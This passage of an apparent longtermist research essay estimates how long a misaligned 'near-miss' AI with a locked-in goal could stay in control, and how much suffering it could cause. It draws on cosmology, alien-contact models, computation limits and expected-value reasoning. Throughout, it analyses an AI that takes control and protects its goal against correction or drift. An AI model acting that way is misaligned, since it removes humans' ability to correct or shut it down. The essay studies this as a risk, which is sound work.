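Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman give reasons to expect a much lower rate. The largest natural risks to humanity are asteroid and comet impacts, supervolcanoes and pandemics, and pandemics don't affect machines. Impacts and eruptions threaten the whole world mainly by throwing up dust that blocks sunlight for years, killing plants and then the animals that depend on them. Machines could run on nuclear power or stored energy until the sky cleared. Future technology could probably also deflect most asteroids.

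A large enough object could still melt the Earth's surface. According to the paper, the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs was the largest to hit the Earth in the last 100 million years, and even its worldwide effects came mostly through the atmosphere. But from 100 million years without a larger impact, we can be 95% confident only that such impacts happen less than about once every 33 million years on average. This record supports the paper's claim that an AI civilisation on Earth could last for at least millions of years. To last a billion years, it would need to deflect asteroids or leave the planet.

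Settling other star systems would help in the same way as storing data at several sites. Suppose a system has settlements around five stars, and each settlement has a one in a million chance per year of being destroyed. If the survivors can rebuild a lost settlement within a thousand years, the chance that all five fail in the same thousand years is about 10⁻¹⁵. Over a billion years, the chance of this happening is about one in a billion.

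An exploding star might damage several neighbouring systems at once, so the settlements must be far enough apart for disasters to strike them separately. However, greater distance makes it harder for the settlements to supervise one another.

### Alien civilisations

A dominant system can't stop aliens from becoming powerful before it meets them. Hanson's estimate of roughly a billion years until aliens become competitors comes from a model of "loud" aliens, who expand fast, last a long time and visibly change the regions they control.

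The model starts from the idea that evolution must get through several very unlikely "hard steps" to turn lifeless matter into an advanced civilisation. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, note that if there are n such steps, the chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to

Tⁿ.

With six steps, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance of producing a civilisation. Some stars last thousands of times longer than the Sun. We might therefore expect most civilisations to appear far in the future, which makes humanity look surprisingly early.

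Hanson and colleagues explain this by suggesting that loud aliens will soon fill the universe, so civilisations like ours can only appear before then. Fitting this idea to what we know suggests that such aliens already control 40–50% of the universe's volume, and that we could meet them in about 200 million to 2 billion years. We can't see them yet because they expand at close to the speed of light, so the light from their territory reaches us only shortly before they do.

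All this assumes that humanity appeared at a typical time for civilisations that might start to expand. In 2022 Tristan Cook built a more detailed version of the model and compared two ways of reasoning from our own existence. The first favours theories on which more observers in our position exist. Using it, he was almost certain that many expanding civilisations will appear in the region we could ever affect. The second treats us as a random sample of the observers who actually exist. Using that, he was about 85% confident that none will, although this figure depends heavily on whether planets around long-lived stars can support advanced life.

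Cook's estimates of timing also vary by scenario. In the scenario that best fits the evidence, there is an even chance that aliens will be visible from Earth within about 1.5 billion years. In another, with far fewer civilisations, the figure is 20 billion years. Forethought's paper cites his work to support its view that we probably won't see another civilisation for billions of years.

*Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the assumption that expanding aliens would be easy to see. It accepts that we see no sign of civilisations using the energy of whole galaxies, which suggests that they are rare or absent. But this doesn't rule out machines that spread without building anything conspicuous. If such machines exist, a dominant system could meet them much sooner than the model of loud aliens predicts.

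These estimates are consistent with a goal lasting millions of years, but they don't justify confidence that it would last a billion. What happens after contact with aliens depends on whether it's easier to attack or to defend. If nobody can take or destroy territory that another civilisation holds, contact would stop a system from expanding without ending its goal. Hanson and colleagues assume in their model that civilisations stop growing where they meet, and they estimate that each will eventually control between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. A near-miss AI could therefore cause suffering on an enormous scale even if it stopped expanding after contact.

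If attack is easier, the result is hard to predict. Suppose a system that meets aliens has a 50% chance of losing everything. Its chance of keeping control is then about 50% if contact is almost certain, as in Cook's first way of reasoning, and 92.5% if the chance of contact is 15%, as in his second. If even a hostile encounter has only a 1% chance of destroying the system, it is fairly safe in both cases. The balance of attack and defence therefore matters at least as much as the number of aliens, and we know less about it.

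Aliens who defeated the AI could end the suffering caused by a near miss, but their own goals could be worse. They could instead make a deal with the AI that left part of the territory under the faulty goal.

### The physical calendar

Some physical limits come later. Forethought's paper puts the end of complex life on Earth at 1–2 billion years from now, and Hanson and colleagues use about 1.1 billion years.

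| Time from now | Event | Effect on a locked-in goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 billion years | The Earth becomes uninhabitable for complex life | Machines might survive for a while, but would have strong reasons to leave |
| 7–8 billion years | The expanding Sun swallows the Earth | Ends any system that has stayed |
| About 150 billion years | Travel becomes impossible beyond a few dozen nearby galaxies | Ends the threat from aliens farther away |
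| Roughly 20 trillion years | The longest-lived stars burn out | Starlight runs out as a source of energy |

The first two dates are a problem only for a system that can't or won't leave Earth. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think millions of years would be more than enough to reach other stars. An institution that gave up new technology too early, to avoid drift, would be trapped on Earth.

The third date could make a goal more secure. As space expands, galaxies that aren't bound together by gravity move apart until nothing can cross between them. If one system controls a group of galaxies when this isolation begins, no outsider will ever reach it. But at a constant hazard rate of 1 in 10 billion per year, the system would have only about a 1 in 3 million chance of lasting the 150 billion years until then. For a 90% chance, its average hazard rate would have to be about 1 in 1.4 trillion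 per year.

The 150-billion-year figure assumes that dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, keeps a constant strength. In 2025 the team behind the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument, which maps millions of galaxies, reported signs that dark energy may be weakening. The evidence had a strength of 2.8 to 4.2 standard deviations, depending on which observations of exploding stars the team included, and physicists usually want five before they claim a discovery.

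If dark energy continues to weaken, distant galaxies could stay within reach for longer, which would give aliens more time to arrive. If it grew stronger, it might eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart in a "Big Rip", though standard cosmology doesn't predict this, according to Forethought's paper. The 2025 result is too uncertain to set a new date for isolation, and it doesn't affect estimates of when the Sun will swallow the Earth or how long small stars will burn.

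Vacuum decay would be a more complete end. Empty space may not be in its lowest possible energy state, so a small region could someday drop to a lower one. The change would spread at almost the speed of light, with no warning and no possible defence, and destroy everything it reached, including every backup copy of a goal. Calculations based on the known particles suggest this would typically take vastly longer than the life of any star, though an undiscovered particle could change the answer. We can't learn much from its not having happened here, since nobody would be left to notice if it had.

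Even vacuum decay might not stop a system from pursuing its goal everywhere. If the universe keeps expanding as it does now, galaxy groups will eventually be so far apart that a bubble of decay in one could never reach the others. A system that had settled many groups before they separated would lose them one at a time, to separate bubbles.

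## How duration changes the expected amount of suffering

A locked-in near miss that lasted a thousand times as long would not necessarily cause a thousand times as much suffering. It would if the AI kept the same number of minds in the same condition throughout, but it might run out of energy, or run the minds more slowly to save energy. The expected amount of suffering from a locked-in near miss is

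P(near miss) × P(lock-in, given a near miss) × E(D × N × I).

D is the number of years the goal stays in control, N is the average number of suffering minds that exist at a time, and I is how intensely the average one suffers. E stands for the probability-weighted average over all the ways a locked-in near miss could go. (A near miss that somebody ended early would need a separate term.)

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5% chance of a near miss and a 20% chance that it then becomes locked in, or 1% overall. If the AI runs 10 billion minds for 1,000 years, the expected total is 100 billion mind-years (a mind-year is one mind's experience over one year). If it runs them for a billion years, the expected total is a million times larger.

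### Which factors have evidence behind them

Training accidents such as the reversed reward in OpenAI's GPT-2 work show that something like a near miss can happen, but not how often it would happen to an AI powerful enough to take control. The case for lock-in is mostly about whether people who wanted to make a goal permanent could do it, not about how likely a botched goal is to become permanent. Physics sets some outer limits on duration, but nobody has measured a hazard rate.

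Physics also limits the number of minds, but the range below that limit is enormous. In *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney compares two scenarios for space settlement. In one, people live on Earth-like planets, and the average star supports 300 million of them. In the other, machines capture most of a star's output to run simulated minds. He assumes 10²⁵ minds per star in that scenario, the same figure as Sotala and Gloor and about 30 quadrillion times as many as in the first. Going from a million years to a trillion multiplies the duration by only a million, so uncertainty about N could easily matter more than uncertainty about D.

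N can't keep growing quickly for long. *The future of growth* (2017) cites the physicist Tom Murphy's calculation that if our energy use grew by 2.3% a year, it would reach the Sun's entire output within about 1,350 years and the combined output of every star in the galaxy within 2,500. Nobody could cross the galaxy in that time. So an AI that lasted for millions of years would spend nearly all of them growing far more slowly than today's economy, if it grew at all.

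There is least evidence about intensity, because it depends on how the goal went wrong and on minds that don't exist yet.

### Why the averages can't simply be multiplied

The last term of the formula is the average of a product, which can be very different from the product of the averages. Suppose a locked-in near miss has a 99% chance of being small and brief (a billion minds for 1,000 years) and a 1% chance of being large and long (10¹⁵ minds for a billion years). The average duration is about 10 million years and the average number of minds is about 10¹³, so their product is about 10²⁰ mind-years. The expected total is 10²², a hundred times as much, because the long duration and the large population occur in the same scenario.

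The error can also go the other way. An AI that gave up new technology to avoid goal drift might last a very long time but never leave its own star system. Suppose the 1% case is now a billion minds for a billion years, and the 99% case is 10¹⁵ minds for 1,000 years. Multiplying the average number of minds by the average duration gives about 10²² mind-years, but the true expected total is 10¹⁸, about 10,000 times less.

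The first two probabilities may depend on the same causes as the rest. Makers who understand alignment poorly are more likely to produce a near miss, and their AI may also be worse at preserving its goal. Anyone making a serious estimate should therefore work out the total suffering in each of a few whole scenarios, then average over them.

### Expected duration

With a constant hazard rate h, the chance that the goal is still in control after t years is e^(−ht). Adding up these chances over every year until a physical limit of T years gives the expected duration:

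(1 − e^(−hT)) / h.

The expected duration is very close to 1/h if h is high enough that the goal will almost certainly fail before the limit. If h is so low that the goal will almost certainly reach the limit, the expected duration is very close to T, and it is exactly T when h is zero. For example, at a hazard rate of 1 in 10 billion per year, the expected duration is about 950 million years if the limit is a billion years, and about 10 billion years if the limit is a trillion years.

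We don't know the rate h, so we average the expected duration over the values we think possible. The credences in this table are invented, and T is a trillion years.

| Credence | Hazard rate per year | Expected duration at that rate | Contribution to the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89% | 1 in 1 million | 1 million years | 0.9 million years |
| 10% | 1 in 10 billion | 10 billion years | 1 billion years |
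| 1% | Zero | 1 trillion years | 10 billion years |

The overall expected duration is about 11 billion years, and about 91% of it comes from the 1% credence in a hazard rate of zero. The median is only about 825,000 years, so the goal is more likely than not to lose control within a million years. The expected duration is much longer than the median because it depends mostly on the unlikely cases in which the goal lasts far longer.

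The average is very sensitive to the 1% credence in the last row, which is the credence we have the least evidence for. If we cut it to 0.1% and move the rest to the first row, the expected duration falls to about 2 billion years. A hazard rate of exactly zero in the last row would be hard to defend, but a rate of 1 in a trillion per year would still give that row an expected duration of 632 billion years and make it account for most of the total. The limit, T, matters more. For an AI that could never leave Earth, with T at a billion years, the overall expected duration falls to about 106 million years, and 90% of that comes from the middle row.

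Tarsney points out that uncertainty about a constant rate has the same effect as a rate that falls over time. Suppose the goal in the table has lasted for 10 million years, which has about an 11% chance of happening. If the hazard rate were 1 in a million, the goal would almost certainly have failed by then, so our credence in that rate should drop from 89% to about 0.04%. Our estimate of the chance of failure in the following year therefore falls from about 1 in 1.1 million at the start to about 1 in 2 billion. It falls because we have learned that the goal probably had a lower hazard rate all along, not because the rate itself has changed.

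### When lasting longer adds no suffering

Running minds takes energy, so an AI with a fixed stock of energy may be able to produce only a fixed amount of experience. Suppose it has enough for 10²⁰ mind-years. It could run 100 billion minds for a billion years or 100 million minds for a trillion years. If the intensity is the same, the total suffering is the same in both cases.

The slower plan may even cause less suffering, because the AI is more likely to lose control before finishing it. With a 1 in 10 billion chance of losing control each year, an AI that spreads its energy evenly over a billion years will complete about 95% of the plan on average, compared with 1% if it spreads the energy over a trillion years.

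This doesn't apply to an AI that only collects starlight. Stars release their energy gradually, so such an AI can use more of it the longer it keeps control, up to the end of the stars' lives. But according to *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017), a star like the Sun loses only about 0.07% of its mass as radiation over its lifetime. An AI that could convert the rest of that mass into energy would have more than a thousand times as much energy, and it could choose when to use it.

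The minimum energy for computation comes from a principle called Landauer's limit. Erasing one bit of information at temperature θ releases at least

kθ ln 2

of energy as heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which relates temperature to energy. The limit applies only to steps that a computer can't undo. A computer could in principle do most of its work reversibly, at no minimum cost, by keeping its intermediate results and then retracing its steps. It would still have to erase bits when it corrected errors or reused memory. The error correction that protects a goal therefore uses up some of the same limited budget as the minds.

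### Whether it pays to wait for a colder universe

Because the limit is proportional to temperature, a joule of energy can erase more bits in a colder place. Sandberg and colleagues use this to suggest why we see no aliens. They may have gathered their resources and gone dormant until the universe cools. The background radiation that fills space is now at about 3 kelvin, or three degrees above absolute zero. As space expands, it will cool to a floor of around 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin in about 1.4 trillion years. A civilisation that saved its energy until then could erase about 10³⁰ times as many bits with it. By their calculation, the mass of the Earth would then power more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

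A near-miss AI whose goal was to create as many minds as possible would have the same reason to wait. If that goal lasted only a billion years, the AI might have created hardly any minds by then. If it lasted 1.4 trillion years, the suffering could be 10³⁰ times greater than if the AI had used its energy immediately. Duration would then matter far more than the simple formula implies.

But waiting is risky, and on these figures the risk cancels the benefit at a hazard rate of about 1 in 20 billion per year, because the chance of surviving the wait is then about 10⁻³⁰. At any higher constant rate, including the benchmark of 1 in 10 billion, an AI trying to maximize the expected number of minds would do better to start immediately.

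Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reject the reason for waiting. They describe a computer whose memory gradually fills with random errors. To clear its memory, the computer has to move that disorder, which physicists measure as entropy, somewhere else. Sandberg and colleagues assume the computer has to move it into the background radiation, which takes less energy when the radiation is colder.

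However, the universe is full of other places to put it. Suppose the AI controls a hot object and a cold one. An engine running between them can provide the work to clear the memory, and the cold object can absorb the entropy. This can continue until the two reach the same temperature. The number of bits the AI can erase in this way is

(S_max − S) / (k ln 2),

where S is the present entropy of the objects and S_max is the most they could hold with the same total energy. The temperature of the background radiation doesn't appear, so the AI gains nothing by waiting for it to fall.

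Bennett and colleagues accept that waiting would eventually be worthwhile, but only once a civilisation controlled all the matter it could reach and had brought it all to a single temperature. Until then, it could trap some of the background radiation in an insulated container and use that as another cold object. They warn that their model of the background is crude and a more realistic one might undermine both sides' arguments.

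Their criticism seems right, because the original argument depends on an assumption that is false of the universe today. A near-miss AI could therefore start running minds immediately without giving up a larger number later. It might then use most of its budget early on, in which case ending its control after 10 billion years would prevent much less suffering than you would expect with a trillion years remaining.

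Working slowly still has some advantage, because a computer that uses energy quickly heats up, and each erasure then takes more energy. In Sandberg and colleagues' model of a civilisation that can get rid of heat only by radiating it into a very cold sky, using a fixed stock of energy 10,000 times more slowly gives only 10 times as much computation in total. In that model, a longer duration increases suffering, but far less than proportionally.

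### Calendar time and experienced time

A simulated mind could run faster than a human brain. If it ran a thousand times faster, it would live through a thousand years in one calendar year. An AI that ran such minds for only a decade could therefore cause more suffering than one that ran the same number of minds at human speed for a thousand years.

If minds run slowly, even an extremely long lock-in could contain very little experience. In the coldest case that Sandberg and colleagues consider, a system the size of a cluster of galaxies needs about 10¹⁷ years to radiate away the heat from erasing a single bit. They note that a civilisation whose sense of time depends on how fast it computes wouldn't notice the delay. Its minds might experience less than a second in a trillion years.

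People usually assume that suffering depends on experienced time. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen (2023) grants in *Welfare and felt duration* that this is intuitive, but argues that no known account of what experienced duration is makes it plausible.

His doubt could change the estimate a great deal. Suppose an AI has enough energy to give a mind one hour of pain at normal speed, but runs the mind a thousand times more slowly, so the pain lasts 1,000 hours by the clock. The slower pain is no worse if only experienced time matters, but it could be a thousand times worse if clock time matters. In that case, an AI with a fixed energy budget could increase the total suffering just by running minds more slowly.

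### Events that cancel long-run effects

Someone trying to prevent a near miss needs to know how much suffering their efforts would avert, which may be much less than the near miss would cause. Tarsney built a model to test whether effects on the far future last long enough to outweigh good that we can do now. He estimates that a million dollars spent on public health in poor countries would provide the equivalent of 10,000 years of healthy life. He assumes, very cautiously, that the same amount spent on reducing the risk of human extinction would raise the chance of civilisation surviving the next thousand years by 2 in 100 trillion.

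The benefit of survival lasts until what he calls an "exogenous nullifying event", after which it no longer matters whether the money made a difference. This could be a later catastrophe that destroys civilisation anyway, or the arrival of a new civilisation that would have filled the gap if ours had died out. If such events happen at a rate r, the chance that the difference persists for t years is e^(−rt), the same expression as for a locked-in goal.

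If humanity stays on Earth at a constant size, the value of the intervention depends on the duration formula given earlier, with r in place of h. Spending on extinction risk then does more expected good than spending on health only if r is below about 1 in 80 million per year. If humanity instead settles space at a tenth of the speed of light, r only has to be below about 1 in 7,400. The volume it occupies grows with the cube of time, so the total grows in proportion to

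∫ t³ e^(−rt) dt = 6 / r⁴,

and a rate ten times lower gives a total 10,000 times higher.

A near-miss AI that spread through space would follow the same mathematics, so uncertainty about its hazard rate would matter even more than in the earlier example. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the rate is 1 in 10,000 per year and a 1% chance that it is 1 in 100,000. The lower rate accounts for about 9% of the expected suffering if the AI stays the same size, but about 99% if it keeps expanding. The effect weakens once the AI leaves the galaxy, because stars are much rarer outside it. In Tarsney's results, lowering the annual rate from 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million raises the total only about 30-fold.

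Preventing a near miss stops making a difference once the AI would have lost control anyway, or once the world that avoided it falls into something equally bad. Suppose a near miss would have a 1 in 10 billion chance of ending each year, but a civilisation that avoided it has a 1 in a million chance each year of entering a similar state. The near miss would last about 10 billion years on average, but preventing it would make a difference for only about a million years.

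Aliens could also settle a region that Earth's civilization left empty. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik supposes that settlement by aliens would cause one unit of suffering and settlement by humane people half a unit. If there is an even chance that Earth's expansion would be no more humane than the aliens', it would cause 0.75 units on average. Earth's expansion would then reduce suffering only if aliens had more than a 75% chance of settling the same region otherwise. Tomasik thinks it is hard to be that confident.

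Tarsney concludes that the case for focusing on the far future still holds, but that it may be better to think in thousands or millions of years than in billions or trillions. At a rate of 1 in 100,000 per year, 99% of the value in his space-settlement model comes within roughly the first million years. Someone who gives a substantial probability to rates below 1 in 10 billion per year would have reason to look further ahead.

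### Should tiny chances decide?

The 1% credence that accounts for most of the expected duration isn't especially small, but it applies only if two other unlikely things have already happened. With the invented 1% chance of a locked-in near miss, the trillion-year case has a probability of 1 in 10,000. If we also require a huge population and extreme suffering, the probability could easily fall below one in a billion, and the case would still account for most of the expected suffering.

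Tarsney's results have the same feature. Under his other assumptions, spending on extinction risk is worth about 160 billion times as much as spending on health, even if we give a probability of only one in a trillion to a future with space settlement, a very low rate of nullifying events and vast numbers of simulated minds.

Fanaticism is the view that a sufficiently large outcome always outweighs a more certain one, however unlikely the larger outcome is. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, finds two recent arguments for this view unpersuasive. The view could still be true, but people can't take it for granted when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous amount of suffering.

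Tarsney suggests measuring how much a conclusion depends on extreme cases by seeing how many of the best and worst outcomes, by probability, we have to ignore before the conclusion changes. In the duration example, ignoring the longest-lasting 1% of outcomes cuts the expected duration from 11 billion years to about 1 billion, and ignoring the longest 11% cuts it to about a million. A decision that depends on the difference between a million and 11 billion years therefore depends on these rare cases.

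Ignoring small chances can leave a large combined risk unaddressed. Suppose a million separate groups each build a powerful AI, and each has a 1 in 2 million chance of creating a locked-in near miss. If every group ignores risks below one in a million, nobody takes precautions, but there is about a 39% chance of at least one near miss. A rule like this can also give different answers depending on whether we describe something as one risk or as many smaller ones.

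Another objection is that nobody knows what the small probabilities are. Tarsney thinks it would be overconfident to rule out very stable or very large civilisations when we know so little. One of his reviewers suggested that the chance of capturing a star's output to run simulated minds might be as low as 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. Tarsney disagrees but admits his own figures are partly subjective. An estimate that depends on choosing between one in a million and 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ mostly reflects the judgement of the person choosing.

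### The simulation argument

Tomasik (2016), in *How the simulation argument dampens future fanaticism*, objects on different grounds. Future superintelligent civilisations might run many simulations of their ancestors, most of them fairly short. If so, most people with experiences like ours may be inside these simulations. When we decide to help someone nearby, our simulated copies make the same decision, so the help happens many times over, whereas only the copies outside the simulations can affect the next billion years.

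Suppose there are a million simulated copies of us for each one that isn't simulated. An act that would otherwise prevent one unit of suffering in the present then prevents about a million across all the copies. An act that would prevent a trillion units in the far future still prevents a trillion, because it has that effect only outside the simulations. This reduces the far future's importance relative to the present from a trillion times to a million times.

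A larger future doesn't necessarily restore the advantage of shaping the future over helping now. If a civilisation with a thousand times more computing power also ran a thousand times as many simulations of us, helping now and shaping the future would both become a thousand times as important. This greatly weakens estimates in which shaping the future always matters more if the future is large enough.

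In *Summary*, an account of a paper by the philosopher Teruji Thomas, Riley Harris points out that the simulation argument is only as strong as our belief that simulated people outnumber others. *The Simulation Argument Reconsidered* gives Bostrom's own probability that we live in a simulation as around 20%. If being in a simulation just meant that we couldn't influence the far future, a 20% chance of it would reduce the expected stakes by only a fifth.

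Tomasik's argument rests mostly on the number of copies instead. A 20% chance of a million copies still multiplies the expected value of helping now by about 200,000. But here too, a less likely scenario dominates the expected value because of the large number attached to it. Someone who gave the scenario a tiny probability and refused to base decisions on tiny probabilities couldn't use the argument against prioritizing the far future. The argument also only makes helping people now look more valuable by comparison, and doesn't reduce the amount of suffering a near miss would cause.

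### Long good futures

Duration multiplies happiness as well as suffering. In *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, Brauner and Grosse-Holz argue that a long future is more likely to be good than bad according to most welfare-focused moral views. They compare what future agents will want with what we would want after careful reflection. The two could match, be unrelated, or be exact opposites. They consider opposite values very unlikely because an agent could have so many other values. If some future agents set out to create happiness and hardly any set out to create misery, the deliberate effects of their actions should be good on balance.

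The argument about opposite values works well for agents whose values drift at random. It is weaker for near misses, because an AI that starts with an almost perfect copy of human values needs only one more mistake to end up with a reversed goal. Brauner and Grosse-Holz also acknowledge that agents with unrelated values could cause terrible suffering as a side effect.

Whether someone thinks a longer future is better or worse depends on how much weight they give suffering relative to happiness. Suppose there is a 90% chance of a good future, with 10 units of happiness and 1 of suffering per year, and a 10% chance of a near miss, with 20 units of suffering per year and no happiness. A classical utilitarian subtracts the suffering from the happiness and gets an expected value of +6.1 units per year, while someone who counts only suffering gets −2.9. If both futures last a thousand times as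 long, both totals grow a thousandfold, so the outlook improves for the classical utilitarian and worsens for the person who counts only suffering. With these numbers, anyone who gives suffering more than about 3.1 times the weight of happiness will think the longer future is worse.

Tomasik, who focuses on suffering, thinks that if humans or their descendants settle space, there is about a 70% chance they will cause more suffering than they prevent. He leaves happiness out of this estimate, so a classical utilitarian could accept it and still want people to settle space. In his Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Tomasik doesn't recommend trying to stop space settlement. He thinks people who share his priorities would have little chance of stopping it, and would prevent more suffering by accepting it in exchange for stronger safeguards.

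The good future and the near miss may not last equally long, which matters even to a classical utilitarian. In the same example, the average becomes negative if the near miss lasts more than about four times as long as the good future. That could happen if good societies left their goals open to revision while near-miss AIs protected theirs.

Being able to change course is valuable because people who discovered that their expansion was causing harm could stop. But Brauner and Grosse-Holz think this adds only a moderate amount to the value of humanity's survival. They modelled a future whose value has a 90% chance of being between −0.9 and 0.9, and found that the option to stop was worth 0.07. It isn't worth more partly because most of the expected harm comes from futures controlled by indifferent or malicious agents, who wouldn't use the option, and a locked-in near-miss AI wouldn't use it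 either.
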